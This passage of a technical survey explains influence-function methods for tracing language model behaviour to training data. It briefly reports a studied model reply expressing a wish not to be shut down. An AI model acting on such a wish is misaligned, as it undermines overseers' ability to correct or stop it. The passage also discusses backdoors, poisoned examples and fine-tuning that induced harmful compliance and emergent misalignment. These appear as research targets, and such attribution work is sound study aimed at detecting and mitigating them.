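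GΔ + cΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε (G + cI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The damped influence formula that researchers already used for neural networks estimates what would happen if one pushed the existing model to fit a training example z slightly better or worse, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they are. Leave-one-out retraining instead measures what the model would have been like if z had never been in the data.

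Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change after retraining from the original starting point ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, and as low as 0.52 for one.

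Influence estimates agree with the PBRF partly because the influence formula is its first-order approximation. A high correlation shows that linearisation and the solver introduce little error, but not that the PBRF measures what a user wants to know. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't require exact retraining. Finding mislabelled examples, for instance, only requires a score that ranks them highly. This reply is weaker when a user wants to know whether a document caused a behaviour, because the PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from that document. The researcher also chooses the damping strength c, and each value defines a slightly different PBRF.

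The idea has nevertheless become a standard reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the same interpretation to language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the definition to groups of examples and evaluates group estimates against the full PBRF rather than against the results of retraining.

### Predictions fade as training continues

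The PBRF ignores the steps of training, but one can also derive influence by following them. Take a single direction with curvature λ, and let g be the example's gradient, η the learning rate (the size of each training step), and r the rate at which the parameter changes with the example's weight. If λ and g stay constant, each step of gradient descent replaces r with

(1 − ηλ) r − ηg.

The last term is a new push from the example, and the factor in brackets scales the earlier pushes at each step. When the curvature is positive and the steps aren't too large, r settles at −g/λ, which is the influence formula for that direction. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the valley from before, r reaches this value in one step across the valley, where the curvature is 100. Along the valley, where the curvature is 1, r has covered 63% of the distance after 100 steps. Stopping early therefore has much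 the same effect as damping, because both limit movement in flat directions.

When the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and r never converges. At a curvature of −5, the lowest in the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues examined, r would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps.

Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between a training run and the same run with slightly different weights, and the bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The actual distance can be far below an upper bound, so they also measured it. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training two networks, a ResNet for images and the language model BERT for judging whether film reviews were positive. They kept the order of the batches and every other source of randomness the same. The measured distance grew exponentially, quickly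 at first and then more slowly.

Schioppa and colleagues then tested the predictions by reducing the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and comparing the resulting losses on 16 test examples with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. They concluded that influence predicts only the effect of a limited amount of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test.

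This fading may not always happen. Koh and Liang's estimates still held up well after long retraining, though only for a very small network and its most influential examples.

The shorter horizon still has practical uses. When BERT misjudged a review, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported the mistake, gave them the review's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. This corrected far more mistakes than doing the same with random examples. On the image task, the gain over random examples was only about 2%.

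Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar pattern with methods that multiply the effects of all the later steps instead of using a single Hessian. They left an example out of one training step, continued the run and compared the outcome with the prediction. For a small digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at a rate a hundred times smaller. Predictions were also better for examples seen near the end of training, because errors had fewer steps to build up.

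Another large error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern networks use AdamW. Correcting the formula raised the correlation for one image classifier from 0.12 to 0.51, and it also helped on two language models.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Even a perfect prediction for one training run may not hold for the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice on the same images, swapping only the order of two images of the same digit. One of those images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

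*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The data determine this distribution, and an example is influential if removing it changes the distribution of A. One can measure the change in its mean, variance or whole shape.

These measures can identify different examples as influential. In a toy problem where networks fitted a curve to a few points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images of digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

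They proved that, under certain assumptions, the ordinary influence formula emerges when one follows training step by step for long enough, even if the loss isn't convex. This is compatible with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because a small change in the data can send one run to a distant set of parameters while barely shifting the distribution over many runs. The distributional result may explain why influence is useful in networks that violate the classical assumptions, although its own assumptions are also idealised. The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* belongs to the same family, since it estimates a shift in the mean over a distribution of models near the trained one.

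An average effect can leave out information that matters for a decision. Panda and colleagues give the example of two suspect data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Someone who plans to train once should remove the first because its effect is reliable, and someone who can train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

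Their own definition treats influence as a statistical test of how easily one could tell, from the result of a training run, whether the data included the example. They express the answer as a number μ, the distance between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 that would be equally hard to tell apart. If the example was equally likely to be included or left out, the best possible guess is right 69% of the time when μ is 1 and 52% when it is 0.1. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

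They argue that a single number is enough because training consists of many similar random steps, whose combined effect approaches a bell curve, as sums of random numbers do. This lets their algorithm estimate μ from the steps of one run. They reported that its scores were much more consistent across random seeds than those of standard influence, and they used it to find poisoned examples that changed the opinions of an 8-billion-parameter language model. But successive training steps are not independent, and the researchers had to adjust for that. A bell curve would also be a poor fit for a behaviour that appears fully in some runs and not at all in others.

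### What each reading supports

Suppose A measures how strongly a model shows a backdoor, and a clean training example has a negative influence on A. If the model is convex and the predicted change is larger than the error bound, one can claim that retraining without this example would make the backdoor stronger. The claim can extend to a group of examples if the bound covers the whole group.

For a neural network, the PBRF supports the narrower claim that pushing this trained model to fit the example slightly better, while holding its other predictions nearly fixed, would weaken the backdoor. The claim depends on the chosen base point and damping. It does not establish whether the backdoor would have formed if the example had been absent from the start, or whether adding a thousand similar examples would remove it.

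For further training, one can claim that a few steps with extra weight on the example should weaken the backdoor. Running those steps tests the prediction and takes little compute. The experiments with BERT give little reason to expect the prediction to hold after many more steps.

A claim about the average over training runs is broader because it doesn't depend on one set of final parameters, but it requires either several runs or the assumptions behind the distributional theory. Such a claim isn't enough to show that a model is safe. If a backdoor forms in one run out of ten, a training example could halve its average strength either by halving its strength in those runs or by making it form at full strength in only one run out of twenty.

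## Computing influence for large models

The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries and fitted easily in a computer's memory. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, and storing them at four bytes each would take four million terabytes. Inverting the matrix would take roughly 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

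The formula −∇AᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z) can be evaluated without computing the full inverse, because it requires only the product of H⁻¹ and one vector. The product H⁻¹∇A takes a lot of computation, but it is the same for every training example. One can therefore compute it once and take its dot product with the gradient of each example, even when there are millions of them.

Calculating that product and the gradients of all the training examples still takes a lot of computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), these two calculations had until then limited influence functions to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

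### Iterative solvers

A computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian, in about the time that a gradient takes. Iterative solvers combine many such products to find H⁻¹v for a given vector v. Koh and Liang used one called LiSSA, which starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + cI)) rⱼ₋₁.

Here c is the damping, α is a small constant that keeps the iteration from diverging, and G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, estimated on a new random batch of examples at each step. After many steps, αrⱼ approaches (G + cI)⁻¹v.

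Flat directions make this slow. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, the steep direction limits α to about 0.01. The solver gets the steep component right immediately, but takes about 460 steps to bring the flat component within 1% of its final value. Damping helps because it raises the lowest curvature. In large networks, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and it must restart for each new behaviour measure.

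Conjugate gradient, another standard solver, normally uses the whole dataset at every step. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it as the standard of accuracy for a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. But they concluded that neither conjugate gradient nor LiSSA gives usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

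The Arnoldi method in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* finds a limited number of the Hessian's eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, and ignores all other directions. Inverting the Hessian then only requires dividing by each eigenvalue. But this discards the flat directions, which Wang and colleagues found to matter for accuracy.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Most methods for large networks replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, because it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. It is the average over the training examples of

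JᵀLJ,

where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and L is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For a language model, this equals the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Researchers can therefore estimate the curvature from ordinary gradients.

Some faster methods use the actual training labels instead of sampled ones. This saves computation, since they need the gradients for those labels anyway, but it can distort the estimate of the curvature. If a model fits its data exactly under a squared loss, every training gradient is zero, so the matrix built from them is also zero, even though the loss still has curvature.

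G can still have eigenvalues of zero, so it needs damping. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. If the average is 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 is divided by 0.101 instead of 0.001, so it counts about a hundred times less. Deng and colleagues note in their survey that the right amount of damping is hard to choose without a known correct answer, and that too little can make influence much less accurate.

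With very heavy damping, the curvature hardly matters and the formula becomes −∇Aᵀ∇ℓ(z)/c, a plain dot product of gradients. A method can therefore include the inverse Hessian in its formula while the damping removes most of the Hessian's effect.

### Curvature from two small matrices

Even with G in place of H, the matrix is far too large. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it by ignoring curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block per layer, and then building each block from two much smaller matrices.

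In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, each weight connects one input to one output. On a single example, the gradient for that weight is the input's value multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the output. Let x be the list of inputs and s the list of sensitivities. K-FAC computes the average of xxᵀ, called U here, and the average of ssᵀ, called S, and approximates the layer's block as

G ≈ U ⊗ S.

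The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of U with that entry times the whole of S. The inverse of U ⊗ S is U⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of ∇A, arranged as a matrix, multiplying it by this inverse gives S⁻¹VU⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while U and S together have two million.

This shortcut assumes that inputs and sensitivities are independent, which can be badly wrong. For example, if a single weight has input x = 1 and sensitivity s = 3 on one training example, and x = 3 and s = 1 on another, the gradient is 3 both times, so the curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of x², which is 5, by the average of s², also 5, and gets 25.

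The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes this error. It takes its directions from the eigenvectors of U and S but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. In the example, this gives 9. Damping is also simple, because it only adds c to each measured value. The directions may still be wrong, and EK-FAC still leaves out curvature between layers.

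Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient is a sum of per-token terms that may not be independent. The researchers computed U and S as if the terms were independent, then used the full summed gradients to measure the eigenvalues. They included only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters, and held the attention layers fixed. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up three times as much memory as the weights for a square layer, and 5.25 times as much for a layer four times as wide on one side as on the other, so for the largest models they had to split each layer into smaller blocks.

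EK-FAC's accuracy can be checked against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is what a damped influence function estimates in a neural network. On small image and regression models and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and it was far faster when computing influence on several behaviour measures. A plain dot product of gradients did worse in every case. On the language model, the training texts that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the model's reply.

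Bao and colleagues extended EK-FAC to models that first go through pretraining and then fine-tuning. They assumed that fine-tuning keeps the parameters near their pretrained values and represented this with a penalty of strength k. Up to a constant, the influence of a pretraining example z is then

−∇Aᵀ(H_f + kI)⁻¹ H_p⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

H_p is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and H_f is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Each Hessian is evaluated at the end of its own stage, as are the gradients ∇ℓ and ∇A, so the formula has two base points. It outperformed the version with a single inverse Hessian in a test of tracing facts to their sources in the pretraining data.

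### Scoring millions of examples

With EK-FAC, the product with the inverse Hessian takes little compute, but calculating the gradient of every pretraining text still takes about as much as pretraining itself. A simple implementation would repeat this calculation for every reply under study.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to score only the 10,000 texts with the most distinctive words in common with the query. This takes little compute but is biased, because it excludes texts that influence the reply by expressing the same idea in different words. Bao and colleagues instead filter by similarity of meaning, which relies on another model to measure that similarity.

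The other way was to score many replies at once, so that each training gradient is computed only once. This requires keeping a vector H⁻¹∇A, as large as the model, in memory for every reply. The researchers compressed each layer's part of the vector to a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 products of one column and one row. This hardly changed the scores, and for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs it takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million.

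Projection methods compress the training gradients too. TRAK multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix P, which turns billions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. The influence becomes

−(P∇A)ᵀ G̃⁻¹ (P∇ℓ(z)),

where G̃ is the average of (P∇ℓ)(P∇ℓ)ᵀ over the training examples and is small enough to invert. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients. They don't necessarily preserve the effect of the inverse Hessian, because each projected number mixes steep and flat directions.

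In the valley, with ∇A = (10, −1) and an example's gradient of (1, 1), the correct influence is +0.9. If the projection adds the two components, the gradients become 9 and 2, the curvature becomes 101, and the influence becomes −0.18, which has the wrong sign. This case is extreme because it reduces the whole model to one number, but a projection of a large network also discards nearly all of its directions. TRAK usually averages its scores over several trained models to reduce noise.

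A dense random matrix for a billion parameters is enormous. LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, avoids building one by projecting a layer's inputs and sensitivities separately before multiplying them together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, reducing each side to 32 numbers takes two matrices with 32,000 entries each. Projecting the million-entry gradient directly to the same final size, 1,024 numbers, would take a matrix with about a billion entries. One can store the compressed gradients on disk and reuse them for later queries.

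DataInf saves computation by averaging the inverses of the matrices ggᵀ + cI instead of inverting their average. Each inverse has a simple formula. Suppose there are only two examples, with squared gradients of 0 and 2 in some direction. With a damping of c = 10, inverting the average gives 0.091 and averaging the inverses gives 0.092. With a damping of 0.1, the results are 0.91 and 5.2. DataInf is therefore accurate only when the damping is large relative to the differences between examples.

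### Adding up the steps of training

All these methods start from the final model. Another family follows the path that training took. A single step of gradient descent on an example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate, and so changes A by about −η∇Aᵀ∇ℓ(z). TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these immediate effects over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

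−Σₜ ηₜ ∇A(θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ).

TracIn needs no second derivatives, so it is simple and takes relatively little compute. But it counts the full effect of each training step, even though later steps undo part of that effect, especially in directions where the loss curves sharply.

To include the later steps, one multiplies each push by their combined effect. For an example used at step t, the change in A at the end of training is approximately

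−ηₜ ∇Aᵀ [∏ₖ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇ℓ(z, θₜ),

where the product runs over all the steps after t, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch at step k. This is called unrolling. If the example gets extra weight at every step, and the curvature λ and the gradients stay constant, the result is the same as in the earlier step-by-step calculation. After K steps, the 1/λ in the influence formula becomes

(1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴷ) / λ,

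which approaches 1/λ as K grows.

In the valley, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the same ∇A and example gradient as before, the influence after one step is −0.09, as the dot product predicts. It rises with each step after that, becomes positive at the eleventh, reaches 0.53 after 100 and settles at 0.9. TracIn gives −9 after 100 steps. The example suppresses the behaviour at first and promotes it later. The dot product and the full formula can therefore have opposite signs and both be right, because they apply to different lengths of training.

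### Approximate and exact unrolling

Full unrolling needs the gradients and Hessian at every step, and a long training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which splits training into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessian as constant within each. It uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. Each segment then has a formula like the one above, which can be evaluated without going through the steps one by one. Wang and colleagues note that SOURCE also treats the gradients and Hessian within each segment as independent.

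The limited length of each segment, like early stopping, has much the same effect as damping. SOURCE is particularly useful for models that have not converged or whose training had several stages. But it needs checkpoints from the training run, which outsiders usually don't have.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. The algorithm starts from the gradient of A at the final parameters and works backwards. At each training step, it calculates how A depends on the weights of the examples in that step's batch, then computes the gradient of A with respect to the model's state before the step. Summing over all the steps gives the rate at which the trained model's behaviour changes with each example's weight. This includes the effects of the optimiser, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients.

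The backward pass needs the model's states in reverse order. Storing all of them would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the others. For T training steps, this takes about T log T further steps, and in practice a MAGIC run takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

One such run scores every training example, but for only one measure of behaviour. For a single test image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one chip, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. For 500 test images, MAGIC would need at least as much computation as 1,500 training runs, while the computation needed for the other two methods would barely change.

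MAGIC also requires repeating the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters and order of examples. Training must also respond smoothly to the weights, so that doubling a tiny change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis is often enough to meet it, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

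### Sampling nearby parameters

A ball that someone shakes gently in a valley wanders much farther along the floor than up the sides, so its movements reveal the curvature. The Bayesian influence function uses this to avoid the Hessian. It collects many sets of parameters near the trained ones, measures both A and the loss on the training example at each, and calculates

influence of z on A = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), A(θ)).

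The covariance is negative if A tends to be high where the loss on z is low. The behaviour then tends to be stronger when the model fits z better, so the influence is positive.

The sampling favours parameters with a low training loss. The probability of a set θ is proportional to

exp(−R_total(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²),

where R_total is the sum of the losses on all the training examples and γ sets how tightly the samples stay around the trained parameters θ₀. Near a simple minimum, the covariance matrix of the sampled parameters is the inverse of the curvature, with γ acting as damping. If the valley describes the total loss and γ is negligible, the samples have a variance of 0.01 across it and 1 along it. The covariance between A and the example's loss is then 10 × 1 × 0.01 + (−1) × 1 × 1 = −0.9. Reversing the sign gives +0.9, the same as the influence formula. Where the loss surface is more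 complicated, the covariance also picks up effects that gradients and a single Hessian miss.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Philipp Kreer and colleagues collect the samples by continuing training with random noise added to each step and a pull back towards θ₀. For each sample, they only need to run the model on the training examples and queries and record the losses. This method works for any architecture and gives scores for individual tokens with little extra computation.

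On the largest models timed, with 400 training texts and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which spends most of its time preparing the curvature. On a network with about two million parameters, EK-FAC was five times faster. EK-FAC can also spread its preparation over many queries. The Bayesian method's weakness is that good samples are hard to get in a large network, and nobody has a reliable rule for choosing γ or the amount of noise, even though these choices partly define what the score means.

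### Which methods keep the inverse Hessian

An argument about how an intervention affects a backdoor often depends on the sign of ∇AᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). A method that drops H⁻¹ can't establish that sign except in special cases, such as when the curvature is the same in every relevant direction.

| Method | Inverse Hessian | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, TracIn | Dropped | Ignores what later training does to each push |
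| Conjugate gradient, LiSSA | Kept | Slow, and must be repeated for each behaviour measure |
| Arnoldi | Kept in the steepest directions | Discards flat directions |
| EK-FAC | Kept within each layer | Ignores curvature between layers |
| DataInf | Replaced by an average of inverses | Inaccurate with little damping |
| TRAK, LoGra | Kept after projection | Mixes or discards directions |
| SOURCE | Kept, limited by the length of training | Treats long stretches of training as constant |
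| MAGIC | Replaced by the exact effect of later steps | Needs a full, repeatable training run |
| Bayesian influence | Implicit in the covariance | Depends on the quality of the samples |

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers mostly compare these methods using the linear datamodelling score. They remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the model and record how A changes, then repeat this for many subsets of the same size. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the removed examples to get the predicted change. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

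The model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is small enough that we can check every subset of two numbers. The influences of the four numbers are −3, −2, −1 and +6. The last column of the table shows the predictions of a faulty method that swaps the scores of the 1 and the 3.

| Removed | Actual change | Predicted by influence | Predicted by faulty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +2.5 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
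| 1 and 3 | +2.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | +1.5 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| 1 and 10 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 2 and 10 | −2.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 and 10 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |

Influence gets a perfect score of 1, although every change it predicts is half the true size. The faulty method gets 0.54, even though it predicts the right sign every time. A high score therefore shows that a method ranks random subsets well, but not that its predicted sizes are right or that it would work for a group chosen because its members are similar, such as a set of poisoned examples.

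### How the approximations compare

Kreer and colleagues compared four methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian method and EK-FAC scored about the same, though the Bayesian method did slightly better on smaller datasets. Both consistently beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity.

In tests by Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC did much better than EK-FAC and TRAK. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the other two reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by training small matrices added to its layers. There MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well, while the other two got the order of magnitude wrong.

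Part of this gap arises because the methods estimate different things. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and the order of the examples fixed when they retrained, so the correct answer depends partly on the peculiarities of that run. MAGIC can capture these because it differentiates through the same run, whereas TRAK aims to estimate the average over runs, and EK-FAC the PBRF. But the result shows that a derivative can predict the effect of retraining a deep network very well, so much of the error in methods that use less compute must come from how they approximate that derivative.

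Even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation around the current weights. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten random seeds in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. MAGIC's average score was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short children's stories, the average score was above 0.99 at both removal levels.

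Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for large numbers of queries. One backward pass can process any weighted sum of queries, so they used a few well-chosen sums to estimate the individual influence scores. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their method SPELL had datamodelling scores of 0.34 on the images and 0.39 on the stories when they removed 1% of the data. Doubling the number of passes raised these scores to 0.45 and 0.55. Their other method, MAGE, reproduced the exact influence values more closely than SPELL but had lower datamodelling scores, because MAGE concentrates on the queries with the largest influences and the datamodelling score weights all queries equally.

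Methods that unroll training approximately have further sources of error. Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, approximations within the formula, and hardware effects such as rounding. They found that the hardware effects were small and that the largest mismatch came from the optimiser, AdamW, which divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Leaving out one example changes both averages, which alters later steps in a way that isn't proportional to that example's gradient.

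Correcting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects in GPT-2, a small language model, from 0.37 to 0.73 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and from 0.48 to 0.84 at 0.00001. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correction raised it from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

With the optimiser corrected, nearly all the remaining error came from treating the effect of each step as linear. Deng and colleagues found a formula that estimates this error for each example without retraining. On two digit classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so the formula can at least identify the least reliable scores.

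They then used the scores to choose training examples during a run, judging each candidate by its predicted effect a certain number of steps later. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds error. For a digit classifier, the best distances they tried were 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

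## Testing influence by retraining language models

The direct way to test influence scores is to change the training data, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. This can test three separate claims. The ranking is right if removing high-scoring examples weakens the behaviour more than removing other examples does. The sizes of the scores are right if the behaviour changes by as much as they predict. The explanation is right if the high-scoring examples affect the behaviour for the reason a person would give after reading them.

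A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, it might correctly rank a forum post above a recipe as a cause of a chatbot's rude replies but overstate the post's effect tenfold. Someone who reads the post might also blame its swearing, when the model had learned to imitate its short, blunt sentences. For language models, most of the evidence concerns ranking, and even that is mixed.

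### Two early verdicts

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the pretraining texts that most influenced the replies of language models of several sizes. One reply expressed a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but otherwise had little to do with it. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they involved survival and machines with humanlike feelings. When the researchers translated some queries into Korean and Turkish, English texts lost nearly all their influence in the smallest model but kept much more of it in the larger ones.

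These results suggested that larger models generalise from more abstract features of their training data. But the researchers judged the texts by reading them, and nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model without the survival stories. The finding therefore describes what the top-ranked texts have in common, but the effect of removing them remains untested.

A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they largely do not. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of such requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90% after fine-tuning on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples.

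The researchers then took harmful replies and used three methods (LiSSA, DataInf and a plain dot product of gradients) to find the most influential training example for each. When half the training data was harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful at least 92% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, no better than picking examples at random. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the reply and each training example, ranked a harmful example first 98% of the time.

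This is strong evidence against those three methods in that setting, but the test favours methods based on similarity, because the right answer was always a training example of the same kind as the reply. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. On two of the three tasks, recognising emotions and transforming sentences, the models did better with the examples chosen by representation similarity. On the third, arithmetic problems, the methods did about equally well.

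They gave three reasons for the failures. One is that a language model's Hessian has so few directions with substantial curvature that, after damping, its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian gave such similar results. But training gradients tend to lie in those few directions, where the inverse Hessian can still matter a great deal unless the damping is heavy.

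Another reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated during training. The remaining reason, which the researchers considered the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This observation is correct but doesn't count against influence functions, because the formula depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance.

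### Which bad advice does the most damage?

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether influence can rank examples that are all bad, using emergent misalignment as the test case. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model graded the answers. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before the fine-tuning.

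Their behaviour measure used the model's own answers to these questions. For each question, it gave the worse answers the opposite sign from the better ones, so that features common to all the answers, such as being in English or giving advice, would largely cancel out.

To test the influence scores, the researchers removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth, varying the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference to the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They also tried choosing examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the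 rate only to about 47%.

Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each group. The model trained on the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a model trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the least influential group had a rate about 20 points lower. The groups in between followed the predicted order fairly well, though not perfectly.

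Ranking examples by their effect was different from recognising bad ones. When half of the data was good advice, WildGuard rated the bad example in a random pair of one good and one bad as more harmful 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC gave the bad one the higher score 92% of the time. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two fine-tuning runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. When the researchers filtered OLMo's training data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the effect was generally in the right direction but smaller than with OLMo's own scores. A list of dangerous examples compiled with one model is therefore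 only a rough guide for another.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to improve the ranking by changing the behaviour measure. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Concept Influence uses

A(θ) = vᵀa(x, θ),

where a(x, θ) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads the text x. A is then large when the trait is strongly active, whatever words the model would use to express it. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

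Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to maths problems. Another model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered this rating substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 with the full dataset and around ten times higher with the selected subset.

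They also tested a shortcut that takes the dot product of v with the activations for each training example, without using gradients. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The shortcut worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the maths problems, whose connection to evil answers is much less direct.

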